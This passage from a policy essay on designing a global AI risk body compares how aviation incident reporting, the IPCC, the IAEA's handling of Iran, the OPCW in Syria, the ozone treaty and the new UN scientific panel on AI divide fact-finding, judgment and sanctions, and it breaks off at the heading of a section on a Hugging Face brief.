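The FAA set up its own reporting scheme in May 1975. The scheme already offered immunity from discipline to pilots and controllers who reported promptly, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence, according to the FAA's official chronology (quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson*, 2008). It failed because almost nobody used it. Connell says that it had received no reports after six months, though Eisenbraun writes that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that a few did arrive.

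Pilots had particular reasons to distrust the FAA's promise of immunity in 1975. Besides their complaints about the near-collision study, they remembered a scheme for reporting near misses that the FAA had run from 1968 to 1971. The FAA offered immunity at first but withdrew the offer after about a year, and reports then fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. In the model's terms, pilots' estimate of *r* was probably high, and most of them gained little by reporting.

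The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the recipient of the reports. The FAA asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to act as an "honest broker", and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. A report went through several steps:

1. A pilot, controller or anyone else who had seen a hazard sent NASA a report. To qualify for immunity, it had to arrive within five days, or within fifteen if the sender had already notified NASA.
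2. NASA checked it for crimes and accidents. It sent those reports on, with the sender's name, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and copied the FAA.
3. An analyst telephoned the sender if anything was unclear, then removed the name and other identifying details, ideally within 72 hours.
4. NASA entered the anonymous version in a database, destroyed the original after 45 days, and warned the FAA or others about urgent hazards.

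The FAA waived discipline for everyone involved in an incident if anyone had reported it in time, except in serious cases like those the 1975 scheme had excluded. NASA's reporting system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts in its first three months, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Its designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. About 70% of the reports revealed human error, which people rarely admit to a regulator.

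This is good evidence for separation, because the offer of immunity changed much less between 1975 and 1976 than who received the reports. But NASA's system also came with guarantees of confidentiality, an advisory committee drawn from the industry, and endorsements from pilots' and controllers' organisations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the recipient. The near-miss scheme shows that immunity mattered too, since reporting collapsed when the FAA withdrew it.

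#### The fight over immunity in 1979

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver but keeping the confidentiality. The FAA still would not have been able to see who had reported, but it could have punished a pilot on other evidence. Bond said the waiver had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

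Bond's critics answered that the FAA had caused much of the damage itself. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the oversight committee, found that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

Fear of leaks can stop people from reporting even when it is wholly mistaken. Under the model, Bond was right that pilots would lose nothing by reporting, because the FAA could not have used their reports. But many pilots did not understand this or did not believe it. The president of their union said that no pilot would provide details and "then have the FAA build a case against him".

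The compromise that took effect that summer kept the confidentiality and narrowed the waiver. The waiver now covered only pilots who had filed themselves, could prove they had done so within ten days, and had no earlier violation since the programme began. The FAA could now investigate those pilots fully and record a violation, but would impose no fine or suspension.

#### Fifty years of reports

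Reports kept increasing under the narrower waiver. They reached about 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and 94,302 in 2017. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the current volume at generally more than 10,000 a month, although February 2026 had only 8,846. The total has passed 2.3 million. Much of this growth must come from increased air traffic and online forms, so it does not measure trust, but it does suggest that a full waiver for everyone involved was unnecessary.

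Immunity still seems to matter, because more than half of reports may involve a broken rule. AOPA points out that about 42% do not, and calls it a myth that most people file to gain protection.

The system also has limits that matter for a global risk body. Voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one hazard may reflect only greater awareness of it. The system does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. This exclusion makes sense in aviation, because investigators will learn of a crashed airliner whether or not the pilot reports it. But it means aviation provides evidence only about confidential reporting of near misses. That evidence would not cover an AI failure that shut down hospitals, which would resemble the crash of Flight 514 more than United's near miss.

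States are also harder to protect than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few countries have leading AI developers, and readers could often guess which one an anonymous report concerned. The FAA could promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it controlled the licence, whereas no international body can promise that other governments will keep buying a country's AI services after an incident. An engineer who notices a dangerous failure is in much the same position as a pilot who notices a confusing clearance, so an international body might do better to collect anonymous reports from engineers, with national regulators agreeing not to penalise those who file them.

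### The IPCC and its line-by-line approval

The IPCC is the usual model for an information body, but its authors review published research, so they do not need governments to admit their own failings. The IPCC (2010) describes its aim as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information", and its governing principles require reports to be neutral on policy. Its authors can estimate how much carbon dioxide the world may still emit before warming passes 1.5°C, but they do not tell a government to close its coal plants or rule on whether it has kept its promises.

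Governments endorse the finished work at three levels of scrutiny, which the IPCC (2024) calls approval, adoption and acceptance:

- They **approve** each summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the scientists who wrote it.
- They **adopt** the synthesis report, which combines the main findings, section by section.
- They **accept** the long underlying reports as a whole, without discussing each line.

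De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how the IPCC handles a delegation's objection to a sentence. The report's authors explain the sentence or offer new wording. If that fails, the chair sends the disagreement to a small group, sometimes an improvised huddle at the back of the hall. If the delegates still cannot agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence by consensus. Changing a statement without its authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, which gives the authors some power. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day.

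#### What approval changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman et al., 2016) compares the drafts and final versions of eight summaries. Each summary grew by 17 to 53% during government review. The researchers followed one summary through each stage and found that its authors had made 598 of the 886 changes before the meeting began, most often to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had held a senior IPCC post, so the team was not wholly detached, but its counts are hard to dispute.

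The exceptions were politically sensitive. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, a section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233, and three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. Several governments had opposed including the figures, which had implications for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some of its authors complained that it had become a summary *by* policymakers. In 2023 Finland proposed naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia kept the line out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

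Government approval does not always remove findings that powerful states dislike. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed including the carbon budget, the finding that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, in the IPCC's summary. According to *Changing climate change*, it was the last part of the summary to be approved. The drafters had expected the objections and prepared supporting evidence for each sentence.

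Governments also control when reports appear. The main dispute since 2024 has been whether all three parts of the next assessment should be ready for the global stocktake, the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those that want some parts to come later, and reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October failed for the sixth time to settle the dates. Supporters of a later date have a case. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the faster schedule as more compressed than any before it, and sets out the view that timing the reports to fit the stocktake would politicise the science.

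Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the dates of the AR7 reports until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, at least one report will miss the stocktake. Governments can also influence the IPCC through its funding. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) noted in March 2026 that the budget was already under heavy pressure after the United States withdrew.

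#### Whether approval compromises separation

Approval does not give the IPCC any power to judge or punish, so the separation is formally intact. The weakness is that the governments whose conduct the evidence concerns can edit its most widely read version. They seem to do so mostly where the text could affect their obligations or bargaining position. Although the IPCC cannot punish them, governments still worry about how courts and treaty negotiators will use its findings.

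Approving a summary also helps governments, because it makes the science harder for them to dispute in later negotiations. Climate litigants cite these summaries partly for that reason. Too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while too little can make its findings irrelevant to policy, as Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's AI panel also has to choose how much to involve governments.

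The compromise seems tolerable for climate science, because the full reports remain available to anyone who suspects that delegates have softened the summary, and few of their findings concern wrongdoing by a particular state. Line-by-line approval would be much worse for a body that investigated incidents, since a government could demand the removal of the finding that its developer waited three weeks. Bressler and Alstott's panel, which would need 90% approval for its findings as well as its advice, could face this problem if it took on such cases. A global risk body could avoid it by letting governments approve its recommendations while its experts published factual findings on their own authority. A state named in those findings could attach a reply.

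### The case for combining the functions

Critics of separation first point out that governments can easily ignore information that carries no consequences. In 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate talks that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing even to "welcome" the report. United Airlines' warning before the 1974 crash is a starker example, because the information reached the regulator and no action followed.

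Acting on information does not always require punishing the person who supplied it. In the late 1970s two pilots told NASA that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet, although the minimum safe altitude, as one of them later learned, was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. The reports were useful because NASA could keep the pilots' trust and the FAA had the power to correct the hazard. An information body without such a partner would have much less effect. If it learned that a widely used AI model was failing dangerously, somebody would need the authority to make developers fix it, even if nobody fined the company that reported it.

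Many domestic regulators combine all three tasks, which further weakens the case for separation. The FAA writes rules, investigates pilots and can suspend their licences. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor objected that the Wisconsin board that had investigated him would also decide whether to suspend his licence. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that combining the two functions does not by itself make a hearing unfair, though actual bias would.

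American law relies on internal safeguards instead. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an official who investigates or prosecutes a case generally may not help decide it. The heads of an agency are exempt, so the members of the Federal Trade Commission can vote to bring a case and later hear the appeal. Companies have long complained about this, but they can challenge the final decision in court.

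A regulator with combined powers can even persuade companies to report themselves. The European Commission investigates cartels, rules on them and imposes the fines, and it gives full immunity to the first member that comes forward with enough evidence. In 2016 it fined a group of truck makers €2.9 billion for colluding on prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion. In the model, this works because each company knows that any of the others may confess first, which makes *q* high for all of them, and because the Commission has a long record of keeping its promise of immunity. A government hiding an AI incident has no partner that might confess first, though the AI developer's engineers might talk.

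These examples show that fairness and candour do not require separate institutions. But the arrangements they describe are harder to copy globally, because a domestic agency's internal safeguards depend on stronger institutions outside it. Courts can overturn the Commission's fines. In 1979 Bond backed down only after a congressional committee had questioned him and called him back for a second hearing. A global risk body would answer to no legislature, and its members might not agree to give a court power over it.

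A single institution could in principle handle the 72-hour rule. One office would receive reports and be strictly barred from sharing them, another would rule on breaches using other evidence, and published rules would reduce penalties for states that came forward. Governments would have little reason to trust that arrangement at first, and one leaked report could end it, much as the withdrawal of immunity ended the near-miss scheme. A separate body would be easier to trust because its staff would have no cases to win. It would still need a legal bar on handing over its reports and an agreement with regulators who could correct the hazards it found.

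## How existing regimes divide fact-finding, judgment and sanctions

Governments already divide fact-finding, judgment and sanctions in the treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. The division differs from treaty to treaty, and each regime has had to deal with states that broke its rules.

### The nuclear chain of decision

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the checks, and a suspected breach passes through several hands:

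1. Inspectors measure nuclear material, take samples and report to the agency's Director General, currently Rafael Grossi.
2. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit.
3. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state has complied. No government has a veto.
4. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires it to call on the state to correct the problem and to report the matter to the UN Security Council.
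5. The Council may demand cooperation or impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision.

The agency can withdraw its technical assistance and suspend a member's rights, but it cannot cut off a country's trade. The inspectors and the governments that judge their evidence therefore belong to one organisation, and another organisation imposes the serious penalties.

In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, and the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Russia and China voted for them. But Iran responded to the referral by ending the stricter inspections it had voluntarily accepted, so inspectors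 had less information after sending their evidence to a body that could punish Iran.

### Iran since June 2025

The latest dispute began in 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium. Iran never explained the particles, or similar traces at other undeclared sites, to the agency's satisfaction.

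On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found in its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, but it put off reporting this to the Security Council. Nineteen governments voted in favour and eleven abstained. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Iran announced a new enrichment site in response.

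Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed them later that month. The Security Council had not authorised force, and Israel has never joined the NPT. Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of writing a biased report that Western governments had used as the basis for a resolution and Israel as a pretext for war. Iranian state media also alleged that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, but published no verifiable proof. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

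Attempts to restore inspections then alternated with new pressure:

- In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a process for returning to the bombed sites. UN sanctions that the Council had lifted under a 2015 nuclear deal came back the same month.
- In November 2025 the Board asked Iran to account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the September agreement, according to Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.
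- On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.
- On 10 June 2026 the Board voted by 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, for a resolution that warned of a referral (the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).
- On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and one member unable to vote because it had not paid its dues.

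The sanctions returned in 2025 through an unusual procedure in the 2015 deal. Any party to the deal could tell the Council that Iran was seriously failing to perform. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. Iran had agreed to this penalty in advance as part of the deal, and its allies could not block it, although Russia and China deny that the three governments used the procedure lawfully.

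In September 2026 the United States proposed a one-year extension of the mandate of the expert panel that monitors UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The panel could only investigate and report, so the veto stopped its fact-finding but left the sanctions in place for the governments that recognise them.

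When the Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral, Grossi asked Iran for access "without any further delay". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had seen only the undamaged power station at Bushehr since the strikes of June 2025. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency could no longer check Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could make up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors had been due to visit on the day the first attack began.

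Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. An American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme also alarmed Iran, and it wanted assurance that its information would not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, 2026, in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

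### Whether separation failed or Iran only disbelieved it

Formally, the roles stayed separate: inspectors reported, governments voted, and the Security Council kept control of UN sanctions. Grossi said during the 2025 war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, which weakens the accusation that he was an accomplice. Iran now argues that its non-compliance results from the attacks. That is plausible for the bombed sites, but wrong for the original finding, which concerned Iran's conduct since 2019 and came a day before the first strike.

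Iran's distrust of the arrangement had some basis. The IAEA circulates its reports on Iran to member states, including both countries that bombed Iran. The agency keeps many details confidential, but Iran was right that its enemies would learn some of what inspectors found. In a more serious earlier case, American officials admitted in 1999 that spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. The Security Council replaced the inspection body later that year.

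Separating fact-finding, judgment and sanctions controls who may impose an official penalty, but it does not stop a member from reading a report and acting on its own. No IAEA rule could have kept Israel or the United States from using force.

Distrust is also only a partial explanation. Iran had obstructed inspectors for years before the war and had cut back their access in 2021. A government with something to hide has a reason to call inspectors biased. Almost any government would also be reluctant to show foreigners what survived at a bombed site while the country that bombed it was threatening to strike again. The case therefore cannot show whether a fully independent information body would have kept its access, or whether an agency with its own power to punish would have lost access sooner.

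### Giving the chemical weapons inspectors the power to name attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a similar structure. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, inspect and investigate. An Executive Council of 41 governments considers possible breaches. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all 193 members, can suspend a member's rights or take a grave case to the UN.

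Until 2018 the OPCW's investigators in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. Identifying the perpetrators was the job of a joint OPCW and UN inquiry, which the Security Council had created in 2015 with Russia's support. The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the findings and vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate in November 2017. The veto ended the only international inquiry set up specifically to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, although a UN human rights commission continued to investigate abuses in the war as a whole.

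Britain and ten other governments then called a special session of the Conference in June 2018. A nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury three months earlier had given Britain its own reason to act. The Conference rejected five amendments, then passed a British draft with 30 co-sponsors by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The 82 votes were 77% of those cast, above the two-thirds needed, but came from only 42% of the members. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* lists India and South Africa among the opponents, along with Russia, China, Iran and Syria.

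The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This applied where OPCW investigators had found that use was at least likely and the joint OPCW-UN inquiry had not reported. The Secretariat was to send its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and share information with a UN body that gathers evidence for prosecutions. Any other OPCW member investigating an attack on its territory could ask for similar help identifying the perpetrators.

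Russia's delegate objected that only the Security Council may coerce states, and called attribution "one of the most important elements" of that power. Iran's delegate said the convention gave the Secretariat no right to assign responsibility, and several governments thought such a change required a formal amendment. Supporters replied that attribution was already within the convention's scope. They also pointed out that a Russian veto had ended the joint inquiry, so the Council was unlikely to create another.

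Russia's argument seems legally weak, because naming an attacker coerces nobody and the UN Charter does not reserve the investigation of facts to the Security Council. It is stronger as a warning that a finding of fact can largely determine the judgment. The convention bans chemical weapons in all circumstances, so a finding that a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin leaves governments with little to decide except the penalty. Likewise, a finding that a government took three weeks to report an AI incident would settle most of a case under the 72-hour rule.

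Opponents then tried to block funding for the new work. In October 2018 the budget received 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the required two-thirds. The full Conference passed it the following month by 99 to 27. The Conference also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to have a working group review the plans first.

In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers expelled four Russian agents who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from nearby. The OPCW did not gain the power to name attackers until two months later, so powerful states may target a body even when it is confined to fact-finding.

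### What the attribution reports led to

In its first report, in April 2020, the OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, while the Security Council imposed no measures. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that the OPCW had never before penalised a member in this way.

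President Bashar al-Assad's government never recognised the team or let it in. It also refused a visa to the lead expert of a separate OPCW team that was checking its weapons declaration, which delayed that work for more than two years. But the government had hidden weapons since joining the convention in 2013, five years before the OPCW could blame anyone, so these refusals are only weak evidence for the loss of candour that defenders of separation predict.

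Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that the inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. Syria's state news agency reported that the decision was made by consensus (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). The suspension had not changed Assad's behaviour, but it left the OPCW with rights it could restore to his successors, who already had reasons to distance themselves from his weapons.

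The case is encouraging for people who want a fact-finding body to say who was responsible. The OPCW took on the new task, survived a fight over its budget and imposed a modest penalty that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. But the case cannot show how attribution would affect a state that had been open with inspectors, because Syria never was.

### Help before penalties in the ozone treaty

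The Montreal Protocol keeps its scientists further from accusations against states. Its three expert panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, and none of them rules on whether a state has broken the treaty. They produce major assessments at least every four years, and the parties draw on these when they adjust their timetables for phasing out chemicals. The technology panel also reviews individual countries' requests for exemptions, so its advice can disadvantage a particular state.

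Suspected breaches follow a separate route:

1. Each government sends the treaty's secretariat its production and trade figures every year.
2. If the figures exceed a limit, the secretariat asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten governments, two from each of five regions. Another state can also make a complaint, or a government can report itself.
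3. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and recommends a response. A government involved in a case may not help to write the recommendation.
4. The meeting of all the parties decides.

The parties can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend a state's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding. Usually they agree on a plan with yearly targets and continue the aid as long as the state follows the plan. They also warn that other members may stop supplying the chemicals if it does not.

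Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it and four other former Soviet bloc countries announced that they needed more time to phase out CFCs, which developed countries had to stop producing by 1996. The committee treated the announcement as a self-report. The parties supported aid for Russia but linked it to progress and better data, and they restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals over its objection. Russia nevertheless stayed in the treaty and kept supplying information. Donors helped pay to close its factories, and it ended CFC production in 2000.

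A later case showed the weakness of relying on governments' own figures. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, whose official data had shown no such production. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and emissions soon fell sharply. The scientists' findings led to this correction even though the scientists had no power to rule on compliance. The parties never formally found China in breach, though they might have been less lenient with a smaller country.

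The ozone cases show that a regime can discuss breaches and attach conditions to help while keeping the accused state involved. They are weak evidence that this would work where admitting a breach is dangerous. Substitutes for CFCs existed, and other governments were willing to pay. A state that admitted making too many CFCs risked embarrassment and lost trade, whereas Iran could fear another air raid.

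### The three regimes compared

| | Nuclear: Iran | Chemical: Syria | Ozone: Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the facts | The Board and other member states; after a referral, the Security Council | The Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General | The secretariat, then the Implementation Committee |
| Who rules | The Board, by majority | Investigators name the attacker; governments decide on compliance | All the parties, on the committee's advice |
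| Who can impose a cost | The Security Council; the IAEA can withdraw aid or suspend rights | The Conference can suspend rights; the Security Council can impose sanctions | The parties can restrict trade, aid and other treaty rights |
| Who can block action | Any permanent member, over new UN sanctions | A third of those voting in the Conference; any permanent member, over UN sanctions | No single state, though the parties prefer consensus |
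| Whether the accused state kept cooperating | Only at undamaged sites after June 2025 | Little under Assad; much more under the new government | Yes |

Russia appears in all three regimes, and its conduct suggests that a state's cooperation depends more on what it stands to gain or lose than on how the regime divides the work. When Russia was accused under the ozone treaty, it accepted scrutiny from other governments and stayed in the treaty even after they overruled it. When chemical weapons findings threatened its ally Syria, it vetoed one inquiry and tried to obstruct the next. The ozone treaty offered Russia money to comply, but it had nothing comparable to gain from findings against Assad.

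The cases also suggest that investigators are safer when the Security Council does not have to renew their mandate regularly. The joint inquiry on Syria lost its mandate to a veto in 2017, and the panel on Iran's sanctions lost its own in 2026. The IAEA and the OPCW's attribution team, which answer to bodies without a veto, are still reporting, although Iran has shut inspectors out of the sites that matter most. An information body that recorded late reports of AI incidents would face the same danger if it depended on the Council, because the United States or China could veto its renewal if it embarrassed one of their companies.

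## The UN scientific panel on AI as a test

The UN already has an information body for one of the risks a global risk body would cover. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, but it cannot make rules, judge states or punish them. Its first year shows how governments react to a body with so little power, and whether anyone else is likely to act on its findings.

### What the General Assembly created

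The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might bias them, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

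The experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI but do no new research. They publish one summary report a year and may add briefs on narrower subjects. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel cannot study autonomous weapons, one of the gaps Rhodes and Kemp identified in 2019.

The annual report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", which gives the panel even less power than the one Bressler and Alstott designed. The panel could report that AI failures tend to spread within a few days and that some places already require incident reports that quickly, but it could not recommend that states make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours.

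The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy and the panel presents its report. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The first one took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres announced several voluntary projects there, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation.

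Those consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which governments first promised to set up the panel. The review falls in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, and the Assembly may then decide whether the panel continues. No government has a veto in the Assembly, so a great power that wanted to end the panel would have to persuade many others, whereas one veto in the Security Council ended the mandate of the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria.

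### How much say governments have

Governments disagreed about how closely they should supervise the experts. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies and the UN's own agencies at a distance.

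The richer countries largely won. Unlike at the IPCC, no assembly of governments edits or approves the panel's reports. During the negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a compromise with an advisory council of forty states, which could amend the annual report if two-thirds (27 states) agreed to each change. The council would also have approved the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds, so 14 states could have blocked the report. States that lost a vote could have recorded their dissent in footnotes.

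Oweke's main criticism is that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. The resolution does not specify who decides the panel's working methods. At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. When the Assembly appointed the experts, Britain's delegate urged them to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

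The panel's first report includes a note that it reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Without a published rule, readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen objected to a given sentence. Oweke adds that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, although the panel's most contested publication so far is a brief.

Conflicts of interest are the other weak point. By Oweke's count, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests but does not require anyone to step aside. Morse and colleagues would have kept people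 with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee and allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. That seems a better rule for a panel that writes about named companies, though it would exclude some of the people who know most about those companies' systems.

The loose rules did let the panel work quickly. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years.

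### The American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. According to Newsday, America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

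The American delegate objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The objection is weak as a legal argument, because the Charter allows the Assembly to create a panel that only assesses evidence. The United States has no duty to answer the panel's questions or read its reports, and two Americans sit on it. The objection makes more sense as a prediction. If courts and foreign regulators come to rely on the panel's findings, American companies could face costs under rules that neither Congress nor any American agency approved. A government that expects this has a reason to object while the panel is still purely advisory.

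Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all forty names together, a government with doubts about one person could only abstain or reject the whole list.

### The preliminary report

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems do not yet exist. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

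Specialists already knew most of this, so the report is more useful as a common starting point for governments that trust few of the same institutions. Because experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran helped write it, a Russian or Iranian official would find it harder to dismiss than a report by an American laboratory or a British institute.

According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The two governments therefore have direct authority over most of the companies that a 72-hour rule would target. The rule would need their cooperation, and one of them voted against the panel.

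Salvaggio criticised the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who build it, but credited the report for one sentence that identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The question of responsibility came up again two months later, when the panel wrote about a single company.

### The Hugging Face brief

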